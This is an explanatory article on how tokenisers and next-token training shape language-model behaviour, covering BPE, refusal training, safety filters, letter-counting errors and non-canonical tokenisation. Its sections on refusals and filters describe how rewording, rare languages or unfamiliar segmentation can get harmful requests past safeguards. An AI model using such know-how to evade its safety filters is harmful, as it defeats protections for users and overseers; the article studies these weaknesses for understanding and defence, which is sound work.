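# How tokenisation and next-token training shape language model behaviour and its vulnerability to text filters

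## How text becomes tokens, and how a model learns to continue and to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a chunk of characters that is often a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens and passes the model a list of numbers, one per token, rather than letters or words. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text to give high probability to each token given the tokens before it. They then train it on far less data to answer requests and decline harmful ones. Many also add a filter, a separate check that blocks or flags text entering or leaving the model.

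A model can understand a request without recognising it as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), notes that users can sometimes get harmful output from a model just by rephrasing a request. When this works, the model must have understood the new wording, or its answer would have been useless. But neither the refusal training nor the filter responded as it would have to the plain request.

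The cause could be the tokeniser, which may split the new wording into unfamiliar pieces. It could be the training objective, which makes a model good at predicting all kinds of text, whether or not anyone should act on it. Or it could be the data for refusals and filters, which covers far fewer forms of language than the model has learned to read. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how each works.

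### Building a tokeniser by hand

Most language models today use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a method for compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller pieces. Translation networks of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. German forms new compounds freely, so even an ordinary word, such as the one for a sewage treatment plant, might be missing. A vocabulary of smaller pieces avoids this problem because it includes single characters, which can spell any word in the same alphabet.

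The procedure starts by splitting every word into single characters. It then counts how often each pair of adjacent units occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it appears, and repeats. The designer only has to choose the number of merges.

The code that Sennrich and colleagues printed contains a toy corpus: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. With a dot for the end of a word, the entries are l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w e s t · and w i d e s t ·. The counts at the start are:

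| Pair | Words that contain it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| e s | newest, widest | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| s t | newest, widest | 9 |
| t · | newest, widest | 9 |
| w e | lower, newest | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| l o | low, lower | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| o w | low, lower | 7 |
| n e | newest | 6 |
| e w | newest | 6 |
| w · | low | 5 |
| w i, i d, d e | widest | 3 each |
| e r, r · | lower | 2 each |

Three pairs tie for the highest count. The code merges the first one it finds, e s, to create the unit *es*. The count for w e then drops from 8 to 2, because the second *e* of *newest* is now part of *es*, while es t and t · both have a count of 9. The second merge makes *est* and the third *est·*. The most frequent remaining pairs are then l o and o w, at 7 each, and the next two merges make *lo* and *low*. Five more add *ne*, *new*, *newest·*, *low·* and *wi*. The ten merges expand the vocabulary from eleven symbols (ten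 letters and the dot) to twenty-one.

To segment a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. For example, *lowest*, which does not occur in the corpus, starts as l o w e s t ·. The first three merges turn its ending into *est·*, and the next two turn its beginning into *low*. None of the other merges applies, so the word becomes two tokens, *low* and *est·*.

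That result comes only from frequency, though it looks like grammar. *Widest* is split into *wi*, *d*, *est·*, even though the corpus contains the word. Small typos also change the tokens more than a human reader would expect. Swapping two letters in *lowest* gives *lwoest*, which becomes *l*, *w*, *o*, *est·*. A reader sees the same word with a typo, but the model gets four tokens instead of two, and only *est·* also appears in the correct spelling's tokens.

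Full-size tokenisers differ from this one mainly in scale. GPT-4's has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Current versions usually start from bytes rather than letters, which lets them handle any script. They also don't merge across the gaps between words, so the same word always gets the same token or tokens wherever it appears, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*. A word's first token usually includes the space before it. Developers set the merges before they train the model and normally don't change them afterwards.

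### One string, many segmentations

A language model receives text as a list of numbers. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The words "In the kingdom of the blind, the" become 818, 262, 13239, 286, 262, 7770, 11, 262. The number 262, which appears three times, stands for "the" with a space before it, and 11 stands for the comma.

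The model looks up each token's number in a table that holds a list of learned values for every token, called its embedding. In the translation networks of Sennrich and colleagues, an embedding had 620 values; large models now use thousands. Training adjusts these values until tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings. A token's number doesn't encode its spelling. In GPT-2, "one" is 530 with a space before it and 505 without, although both tokens contain the same three letters. A model has to learn spelling from its training text, which is partly why questions about the letters in a word can be harder for it than they look.

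A tokeniser picks one of many possible ways to segment a string. A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps, each of which can be cut or left uncut, so if every substring were in the vocabulary, there would be 2^(*n*−1) segmentations. For the seven symbols of *lowest·*, that makes 64. The toy vocabulary permits only twelve, because there are three ways to build *low* (l + o + w, lo + w, low) and four ways to build *est·* (e + s + t + ·, es + t + ·, est + ·, est·). For GPT-2, Vieira and colleagues count 78 segmentations of the twelve-character string "Hello, world", against a maximum of 2,048. Real vocabularies allow far fewer segmentations than the maximum, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

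For a given text, BPE always returns the same token sequence, called the canonical tokenisation. Every other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) writes T(*x*) for the set of all token sequences that decode to the string *x*, and *t*<sub>c</sub> for the canonical one. Because every sequence in T(*x*) decodes to exactly the same characters, any difference in a model's behaviour on two of them in an experiment must come from the segmentation, not the wording. Rewording a request changes both the tokens and the words, so it can't isolate the effect of segmentation.

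Non-canonical sequences never appear in the training data of a model trained on the output of a deterministic tokeniser. The model still gives each of them some probability because, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains, the last step of the network never assigns exactly zero to any token in the vocabulary. Findings differ on how small that probability is. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical sequence is in practice the most likely one, with a probability very close to the total for the text. Vieira and colleagues, who ran four newer models on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, report that the most likely segmentation of the corpus is often non-canonical. The two findings may be compatible, because a long text has many places to deviate from the canonical sequence, and one deviation that raises the probability is enough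 to make a non-canonical sequence the most likely overall.

None of this settles whether a model can *use* a non-canonical sequence. Instruction-tuned models can, to a surprising degree, as Zheng and colleagues found.

### Learning to continue

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, consists of next-token prediction. For a text with tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, the model supplies a probability for each token given those before it. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

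$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token adds nothing to the loss L if the model gave it probability 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, L is also the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence.

Take the proverb again, and let the text after "the blind, the" continue with three tokens: "one" (with its space), a hyphen, and "eyed". GPT-2's probability for the first is 0.98, according to Vieira and colleagues. Suppose, to have figures for the other two, that the hyphen gets 0.5 and "eyed" gets 0.9. The loss over the three tokens is

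$$-\ln 0.98 - \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.02 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.82$$

and the three tokens together have probability 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.44. Most of the loss comes from the hyphen, so a training step on this text would change the model mostly in the direction of expecting a hyphen there.

The same prompt shows how tokeniser and objective interact. If a user types an extra space after the final "the", BPE gives that space its own token. The proverb must then continue with "one" *without* a leading space. GPT-2's probability for that token falls from 0.98 to 0.0000005, so the loss on it rises from 0.02 to about 14.5, and the model writes about "ills of the world" instead. This happens because a space before a word in GPT-2's training text was nearly always part of that word's token, so a separate space token followed by "one" was very rare.

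Vieira and colleagues confirm that the model still has the knowledge. Their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the segmentations compatible with the characters so far, instead of relying on the tokeniser's single choice. For the unfinished string "Hello, worl", the tokeniser's choice leads GPT-2 to "Hello, worlwide", while the summed version puts 98 per cent of the probability on "Hello, world". This is a small, harmless case of a model having an ability that one form of input fails to elicit, and the tokeniser is plainly at fault. GPT-2 is old and weak, though, and later failures that look similar may have other causes.

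To generate text, a program runs the model on the tokens so far, receives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which are often adjusted to favour the more likely tokens. For the proverb, greedy decoding takes seven rounds to write "one-eyed man is king" with its full stop and closing quotation mark. In this ordinary loop, the model cannot remove a token. It can write a correction later, but the earlier tokens remain part of the input for everything that follows.

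A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training data. To get answers from base models in their tests, Zheng and colleagues had to put each instruction into a template with the words "Question" and "Answer". The loss contains no term for whether a request should be answered. It is computed in the same way for a paragraph of Swahili, a page of chemistry and a forum quarrel, and a model that predicts them well has, in some working sense, learned to read them.

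### Learning to answer, and to refuse

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the later stages of training in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and the intermediate versions of its models as well as the finished ones. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow pretraining, in that order. This order is now typical, although many developers skip one of the steps.

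Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. It uses the loss from above, but the sum usually runs over only the response tokens, with the request tokens serving as context. The model therefore learns what to write after a request but gets no further training in continuing the request itself. Refusal training by examples uses the same procedure on data in which some requests are harmful and the responses to them decline. The model learns that a polite refusal is the likely continuation of such requests. Whether it refuses a new request depends on whether the network internally treats that request as similar to the harmful ones, which the examples determine only indirectly.

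Training by reward works on whole responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scores may come from human raters, a model that imitates those raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. For refusals, responses that decline harmful requests score highly and, if the developers are careful, so do responses that answer harmless ones.

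The safety score of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was 64.8 after supervised training, 65.3 after preference tuning and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues then extended the reinforcement learning to 2,300 steps on the same dataset, and the score rose to 83.6. The longer run added no new kinds of training request, so the last increase apparently came from more practice on the existing ones.

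Reasoning models such as this one write intermediate text, the chain of thought, before the final answer. The same loop produces the tokens in both. But the chain of thought gives the model more of its own text to condition on, which can affect whether it complies, and refusal training now has to shape this text as well as the answer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes one way to do this. The model being trained generates its own safety examples, with some steering towards refusal, and a classifier screens them. Replacing the classifier, Llama Guard 3, with *WildGuard* (2024) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost the same safety scores. *ThinkSafe* concludes that the steering is responsible for the results and that the choice of classifier hardly matters. This conclusion is reasonable, but two classifiers with similar training data may also share blind spots, which swapping one for the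 other would not reveal.

Developers also look for requests that get past the refusals and add them to the training data, a method called adversarial training. It helps, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as almost universal among leading models. But they note that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so each round of training addresses attacks from the previous round.

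### How much text teaches refusal

Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion in a second phase and 50 to 100 billion in a third. Safety datasets are tiny by comparison. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports that WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training, contains just over 262,000 pairs of prompt and response. If each pair averages a thousand tokens, which is a generous guess, the dataset has 262 million tokens, or about one part in 22,500 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The dataset and pretraining figures come from different projects. Companies with closed models differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and their safety datasets may well be larger, but only an enormous increase would make them more than a tiny fraction of the pretraining text.

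Filters are trained on similar amounts of data. The training set for *WildGuard* has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. For variety, it combines synthetic requests, both plain and adversarial, with real conversations between users and models and examples from human annotators. It also includes harmless requests of each type.

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, but even a small dataset can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. However, a small dataset can't cover every setting where the behaviour should apply. Pretraining text comes from across the internet, in many languages, registers and notations, and a model learns to follow requests in many of them. A few hundred thousand safety examples sample that range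 thinly, and whether the refusals carry over to the rest depends on how the model generalises. When its abilities carry over but its refusals don't, the gap is called mismatched generalisation. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data, as one would expect if refusals generalise less well than abilities.

### Filters, and the price of blocking too much

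A filter can check the request before it reaches the model, check the response afterwards, or do both. An input filter is quick and can stop a bad request before the model runs, but it has to predict the answer from the request alone. An output filter checks the answer itself, so it may catch a plainly harmful reply to an oddly worded request that seemed harmless, but only after the model has generated the reply. Bengio and colleagues describe a growing use of several layers together, though they don't recommend a particular arrangement. The layers are a model with refusal training, an input filter, an output filter and further monitors, some of which read the chain of thought or the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally.

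The simplest filter is a word list. It takes almost no compute, but it matches strings regardless of meaning, so a synonym gets past it while a question about how to kill a frozen computer program may be blocked. Statistical filters measure how unusual a text is. One method computes the next-token loss of a request and flags the request if the loss is very high. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a related filter that learns what ordinary, safe prompts look like and treats a prompt far from all of them as suspect. This filter needs no catalogue of attacks, but it also treats harmless prompts as suspect when they are written in an unusual way.

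Trained classifiers are the most common type of filter in current research. Many are themselves language models, smaller than the one they guard, with their own tokeniser and fine-tuning on labelled examples. Their performance depends heavily on the test. *AprielGuard* reports that one filter has an F1 score of 0.95 on WildJailbreak but 0.49 on WildGuardMix, the collection from *WildGuard*. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Part of the difference may come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set, which affects F1. But a gap this large suggests that the filter detects one family of attacks much better than the other.

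A filter could catch every rewording by blocking everything, but this would cause over-refusal, the declining or blocking of harmless requests. Over-refusal leaves legitimate questions unanswered, and the people most affected are often those whose work sounds alarming, such as doctors, security engineers and novelists. Many requests are also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats, which a public health student and an attacker could ask in the same words.

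Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of a filter's alarms are false in use than in testing. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Benchmarks don't show this because they usually contain harmful and harmless requests in roughly equal numbers. The WildJailbreak test set in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), for example, is 52 per cent harmful and 48 per cent benign.

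Published false-alarm rates can also make a filter look worse than it is. *Trust The Typical* compares filters by their false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to detect 95 per cent of harmful prompts. On the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix, the rate is 85 per cent for a classifier named MD-Judge and 100 per cent for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, which would make both useless. But the test counts every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, including those that human annotators had labelled harmless. When a filter correctly lets one of these harmless prompts through, the test counts a miss, so the threshold has to drop further to reach 95 per cent, which can cause more false alarms.

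The usual remedy is to train on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. WildJailbreak includes such prompts, and another of the datasets in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* has a "semi-benign" class, with toxic vocabulary but benign aims, that is treated as harmless in training. These examples teach a classifier that alarming words can have a harmless purpose. It needs other examples to learn to catch harmful requests that have been reworded to look harmless.

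## Counting the letters in "strawberry"

For several years, chatbots that could solve hard equations miscounted the r's in "strawberry", often answering two instead of three. The usual explanation is that a model receives token numbers instead of letters. The tokeniser of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, splits the word into *st*, *raw* and *berry* when no space comes directly before it, so the model receives 302, 1618 and 19772. With a space before it, the whole word is a single token.

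This is true, but it doesn't make counting impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that every letter of a text lies in exactly one of its tokens. The count for the text is therefore the sum of the counts for the tokens:

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{st}) + \#_r(\text{raw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3$$

Because the vocabulary is finite, a table of how many times each letter appears in each token would cover every possible text. For GPT-4o's roughly 200,000 tokens and the 26 lower-case letters, the table would have about 5.2 million entries, most of them zero. That is small compared with the billions of learned values in a large model.

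Locating a letter in a word takes more information than counting how often it occurs. To find the last r, a model has to add the lengths of *st* and *raw* to the position of the last r within *berry*, which gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 when counting from 0, as programmers do. A finite table could also hold these lengths and positions.

Boman's argument concerns what a model could represent, and he reports no experiments. A real model has to learn the table from text that rarely spells words out, then look up the right entries and add them. It could fail at either step.

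### Learning to spell without seeing letters

Models do learn a good deal of spelling. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to spell out a token from its embedding alone, and found a surprising amount of information about letters in several models. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used probes to test whether models encode which letters a token contains. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal numbers. If it works on new examples, those numbers contain information about the property. The probes generally worked better on larger models, and the result also held for Arabic, Devanagari and Cyrillic letters.

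Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can score well by detecting length alone. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, removed this advantage by matching the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. Their probes were then right 84 per cent of the time for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 75.5 per cent for GPT-2, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These are old models, but detecting whether a letter is present with 84 per cent accuracy is far from knowing how many times each letter appears in every token.

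To find out where the knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text. The probe reached 66.7 per cent on a model trained on ordinary web text. It still reached 58.2 per cent when they replaced every letter in the training text at random, which should have destroyed all knowledge of spelling. The remaining information came from the tokeniser. In the toy tokeniser of the previous section, the first merge joins every e to a following s, so within a word a token ending in e never comes directly before one beginning with s. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore learns something about their letters.

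English spelling provides another clue, because some letters rarely follow others. Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokeniser that ignores merges and cuts words every three letters. The probe's accuracy was at chance (50.1 per cent) for pieces at the start of a word, but reached 80.3 per cent for later pieces, where the preceding letters narrow down what can come next. Meaning and grammar also contribute a little. Words such as *slip*, *slide* and *slope* share letters and a related meaning, and many past-tense verbs end in *-ed*. Removing word endings from the training text lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

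All of this evidence about letters is indirect, and it is weaker for long tokens. In the model trained on ordinary text, the probe was right 80.4 per cent of the time for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3 per cent for tokens of seven or more. Larger models may also learn about letters from word lists and spelling lessons in their training text, and Sato and Sasano couldn't rule this out even for their own models.

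### Counting letters and finding them

In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested how well models use what they know. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a text collection, with equal numbers of each length, and set four tasks. They told the models to reply with only a number, so the models couldn't spell the word out first. The seven models date from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama models and Mistral-7B.

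| Task | Answer for r in "strawberry" | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 3 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 8 (all letters) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | 8 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Counting a letter, as in the famous question, is the easiest of the four tasks, and the average score of 77 per cent probably overstates the models' ability. Most letters in a short string occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would do well. Mistral-7B, the weakest model overall, scored 72 per cent, ten points more than the far larger Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy also fell more steeply than any other model's as the true count rose. Uzan and Pinter report that models tended to count too low on this task, which is consistent with defaulting to small numbers such as "1".

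They then calculated how strongly correct answers went together with various properties of the string. A correlation of −1 or 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none at all. These are the values for GPT-4o, the best model:

| Task | Length of string | True answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.01 | n/a |
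| Count the different letters | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.11 | n/a |
| Find the first occurrence | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Find the last occurrence | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

When models count a letter, the number of tokens hardly affects errors, but a higher true count makes them more likely. Boman similarly predicted that length and repeated letters would cause errors even after allowing for the number of tokens. When models locate a letter, the length of the token that contains it is the best predictor of errors. This would be expected if a model represents roughly which letters a token contains but not their exact positions. The pattern is less clear in the weaker models, where the letter's true position often predicts errors better than token length does.

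None of these correlations is strong. The near-zero values for the number of tokens could also result from two effects that cancel out. Longer strings tend to have more tokens and are harder, but among strings of the same length, more tokens means fewer letters per token, which may make the task easier.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, supports this reading. It tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including recent Qwen and Gemma models, on English words and random strings of matching length. In one task, the models had to give the total number of letters. Without reasoning, they were right for 97.7 per cent of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2 per cent of those with six or more tokens. Length may explain this drop, since words with many tokens are usually long. The results for random strings also suggest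 that splitting a word into more tokens does not make counting harder. The random strings averaged 1.9 letters per token, against 3.2 for English, so they had more tokens at the same length. Across all tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random strings showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

The number of letters inside each token therefore explains the errors better than the number of tokens does. Gemma 4, whose tokeniser split "undeclared" into *unde*, *cl* and *ared*, gave the word's length as 11 instead of 10. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that models handle some letter tasks better when they receive single characters. The near-perfect score on single-token words doesn't contradict this, since such words tend to be common and a model may have memorised their lengths.

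### The right count inside a wrong answer

If a model encodes roughly how many r's are in each token, the error may come later, when the model has to turn that information into an answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point of failure in twelve models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters; half were base models and half were instruction-tuned.

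Each prompt was a sentence that stopped just before the count, and the most likely next token was taken as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The base models scored close to that, and most of the instruction-tuned ones scored about 40 per cent. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Always answering "1" is wrong two times out of three when the counts are balanced, which helps explain why these scores are much lower than those Uzan and Pinter found. Most of their models were also larger.

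Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words it hadn't seen in training. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the right count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers (the successive stages of computation in the network). They could recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, so some of the information is apparently lost between the word and that point.

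One way to trace how the answer forms is to apply the network's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to earlier layers as well. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, components in its last two layers shifted about 21 percentage points of probability away from the correct count and towards the wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shift was about 7.5 points and came almost entirely from one component of the final layer. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern.

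Datta and colleagues ran a causal test called activation patching, using pairs of prompts that differed in the word or the letter. They copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on the other and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. They found no component that specialised in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. Instead, small contributions came from many places. One component in Qwen's final layer made the correct answer less likely, which supports the idea of late suppression.

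Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right answer and then override it, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. A probe trained for the letter r has learned to extract one count, whereas the model has to work out from the prompt which letter to count. Information that a trained probe can extract isn't necessarily in a form that the model can use. The measured shift is also hard to interpret, because the analysis included only wrong answers. In those cases the wrong number must end up more probable than the right one, and the gap can grow in later layers simply because early layers give little probability to any number. Still, the habit of answering "1" regardless of the word shows that a model can give a default answer even when its network contains information about the right one. This may be an instance of the pull towards likely answers, which shift ciphers show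 more clearly.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, September 2026) tested larger models on a related task in which the items are visible and no spelling is needed. Seven instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters counted the items in lists of 3 to 15. Several Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B often gave an even number for a list of odd length, while Llama 3.1 70B, when wrong, nearly always counted too low. In one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for ten items but only 5 per cent of the time for eleven.

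The tokeniser probably did not cause these errors. Lists of random strings had about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words, yet every model counted their items more accurately, by 7 to 24 points. Random strings are also more distinctive, which may have helped. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, so the information was again present in the model.

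Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by reversing and halving the output of a component in a late layer. This fixed 20 to 25 per cent of the selected errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma, although Gemma made the same kind of mistake. When they applied the change more widely to Qwen, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The late layers affect the count, but altering this one component doesn't reliably correct it.

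### What reasoning and spelling out can fix

A model that is allowed to write before answering can spell the word out with each letter in its own token, then count the letters. Boman predicts that a correct spelling in the preceding text will improve the answer and a corrupted one will make it worse. On Opper's *How many r are in strawberry?*, a demonstration page from an AI company, all four models answered three, and GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 spelled the word out in their answers. Success on this one word proves little, though, because models may have learned the answer from the many discussions of it online. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but users found that it still failed on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026).

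*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a broader test of ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as masking digits in card numbers or reading a board game drawn in text. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did far better than DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly. R1 correctly rebuilt a text from a log of keystrokes 94 per cent of the time, while V3 never did. In finding the differences between two grids of characters, R1 had an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.07 for V3, but it used 12,665 tokens on average, compared with 1,331 for V3.

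To rule out differences between models, Hou and colleagues also ran a single model, o4-mini, with different amounts of reasoning. It scored 42 per cent at detecting diagonal lines on the game board with little reasoning and 97 per cent with a lot, using about six times as many tokens. This is good evidence that many of the failures come from having to answer quickly. Yet reasoning doesn't always help. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters did better than its ordinary counterpart on some tasks and worse on others, and one with 7 billion did worse on most. The 7-billion-parameter model also got worse at converting biological sequences when it had to reason for more than about 2,000 tokens.

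Larni and colleagues found that reasoning had mixed effects in the newer open models too. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with and without reasoning on the four easier tasks. When Qwen3.6-27B had to judge whether strings read the same backwards, reasoning raised its score from 91.9 to 95.5 per cent with no worked examples in the prompt, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent with four examples.

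These models still find it very hard to locate characters by position in long texts. When Larni and colleagues asked for the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best model, GPT-OSS-20B, was exactly right 6.75 per cent of the time with reasoning and four examples. No other model they tested exceeded 0.5 per cent. They did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

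Spelling a word out can reveal its letters, but the model still has to count them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many repeated items a model can count before it starts to fail. One leading model was almost always exact up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on changed the limit by a median of zero and multiplied token use by a median of 224. The items in such lists are already separate, so writing them out may add little. The limit can also depend on the separator, as one leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

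Unlike counting letters, reading altered text often doesn't require exact knowledge of them. Hou and colleagues asked models to restore text in which similar-looking characters had replaced some letters, as can happen when a computer reads a scanned page. GPT-4 restored 79 per cent of the texts exactly, and GPT-5 restored 91 per cent. With little reasoning, o4-mini restored only 20 per cent exactly, but its output was still 94 per cent similar to the original text. The surrounding words help to identify a damaged one, so a model can often read a word whose letters it would struggle to count.

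## The same sentence cut into different tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can also read intact text that is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. They gave instruction-tuned models ordinary questions in non-canonical segmentations and compared the scores with those for the canonical tokenisation.

### Twenty benchmarks in unfamiliar pieces

The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In 11 of the 20 benchmarks, the model chooses from a list of options and replies with only its choice. In the other 9, it writes an answer, for example to a school maths problem or a trivia question.

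Zheng and colleagues cut the questions in two ways. Character-level segmentation gives each character its own token, so the toy tokeniser's *low*, *est·* becomes *l*, *o*, *w*, *e*, *s*, *t*, *·*. Random segmentation splits the canonical tokens further, with every possible result equally likely, and might produce *lo*, *w*, *es*, *t*, *·*.

The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

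| Model | Random, all 20 | Characters, all 20 | Characters, multiple choice | Characters, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Qwen kept most of its accuracy when text was split into single characters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 87.3 per cent with canonical tokens and 78.8 per cent with character-level ones. In Chinese, the same change lowered its score from 77.8 to 74.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 78.8 to 76.8 per cent on maths problems.

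The percentages for the weaker models overstate their robustness, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test keeps part of its score. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, character-level segmentation cut OLMo's accuracy from 85.4 to 36.4 per cent, so it kept 43 per cent of its score. But guessing alone would get 25 per cent. OLMo had 60.4 points above that level and kept only 11.4 of them, or 19 per cent. The same correction hardly affects Qwen, which fell from 94.4 to 90.8. Robustness to segmentation therefore varies more between these models than the averages suggest, and the models with higher canonical scores were also more robust.

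Zheng and colleagues produced segmentations between the canonical one and single characters by running BPE but skipping each merge with a fixed probability, from 0.1 to 0.9. Performance tended to fall as the number of tokens grew.

The models generally wrote their answers in canonical tokens, however the question was segmented. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is why non-canonical segmentation harmed written answers less than multiple-choice ones. After a sentence or two, the model has some normally segmented text of its own to work from, whereas a model that replies with a single letter has none.

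### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models cope much less well. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama, from successive stages of training. They gave each version open-ended instructions as single characters and scored the spelling and grammar of its responses. The spelling score is the share of words that appear in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. The grammar score is 1 minus the number of errors per word, but a text that scores below 0.5 on spelling gets 0 for grammar.

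The base models scored at most 0.317 on spelling and 0.260 on grammar. When someone who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, one model began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on about having guests at home. The reply was badly misspelled but somewhat related to the request. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model understand the text but take it to be full of misspellings. This makes sense because BPE breaks misspelt words such as *lwoest* into smaller pieces, so a run of very short tokens in ordinary training text is often a sign of a typo. A base model has learned to continue text in the same style, and badly spelt text usually continues with more bad spelling. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean answer even when the request is messy.

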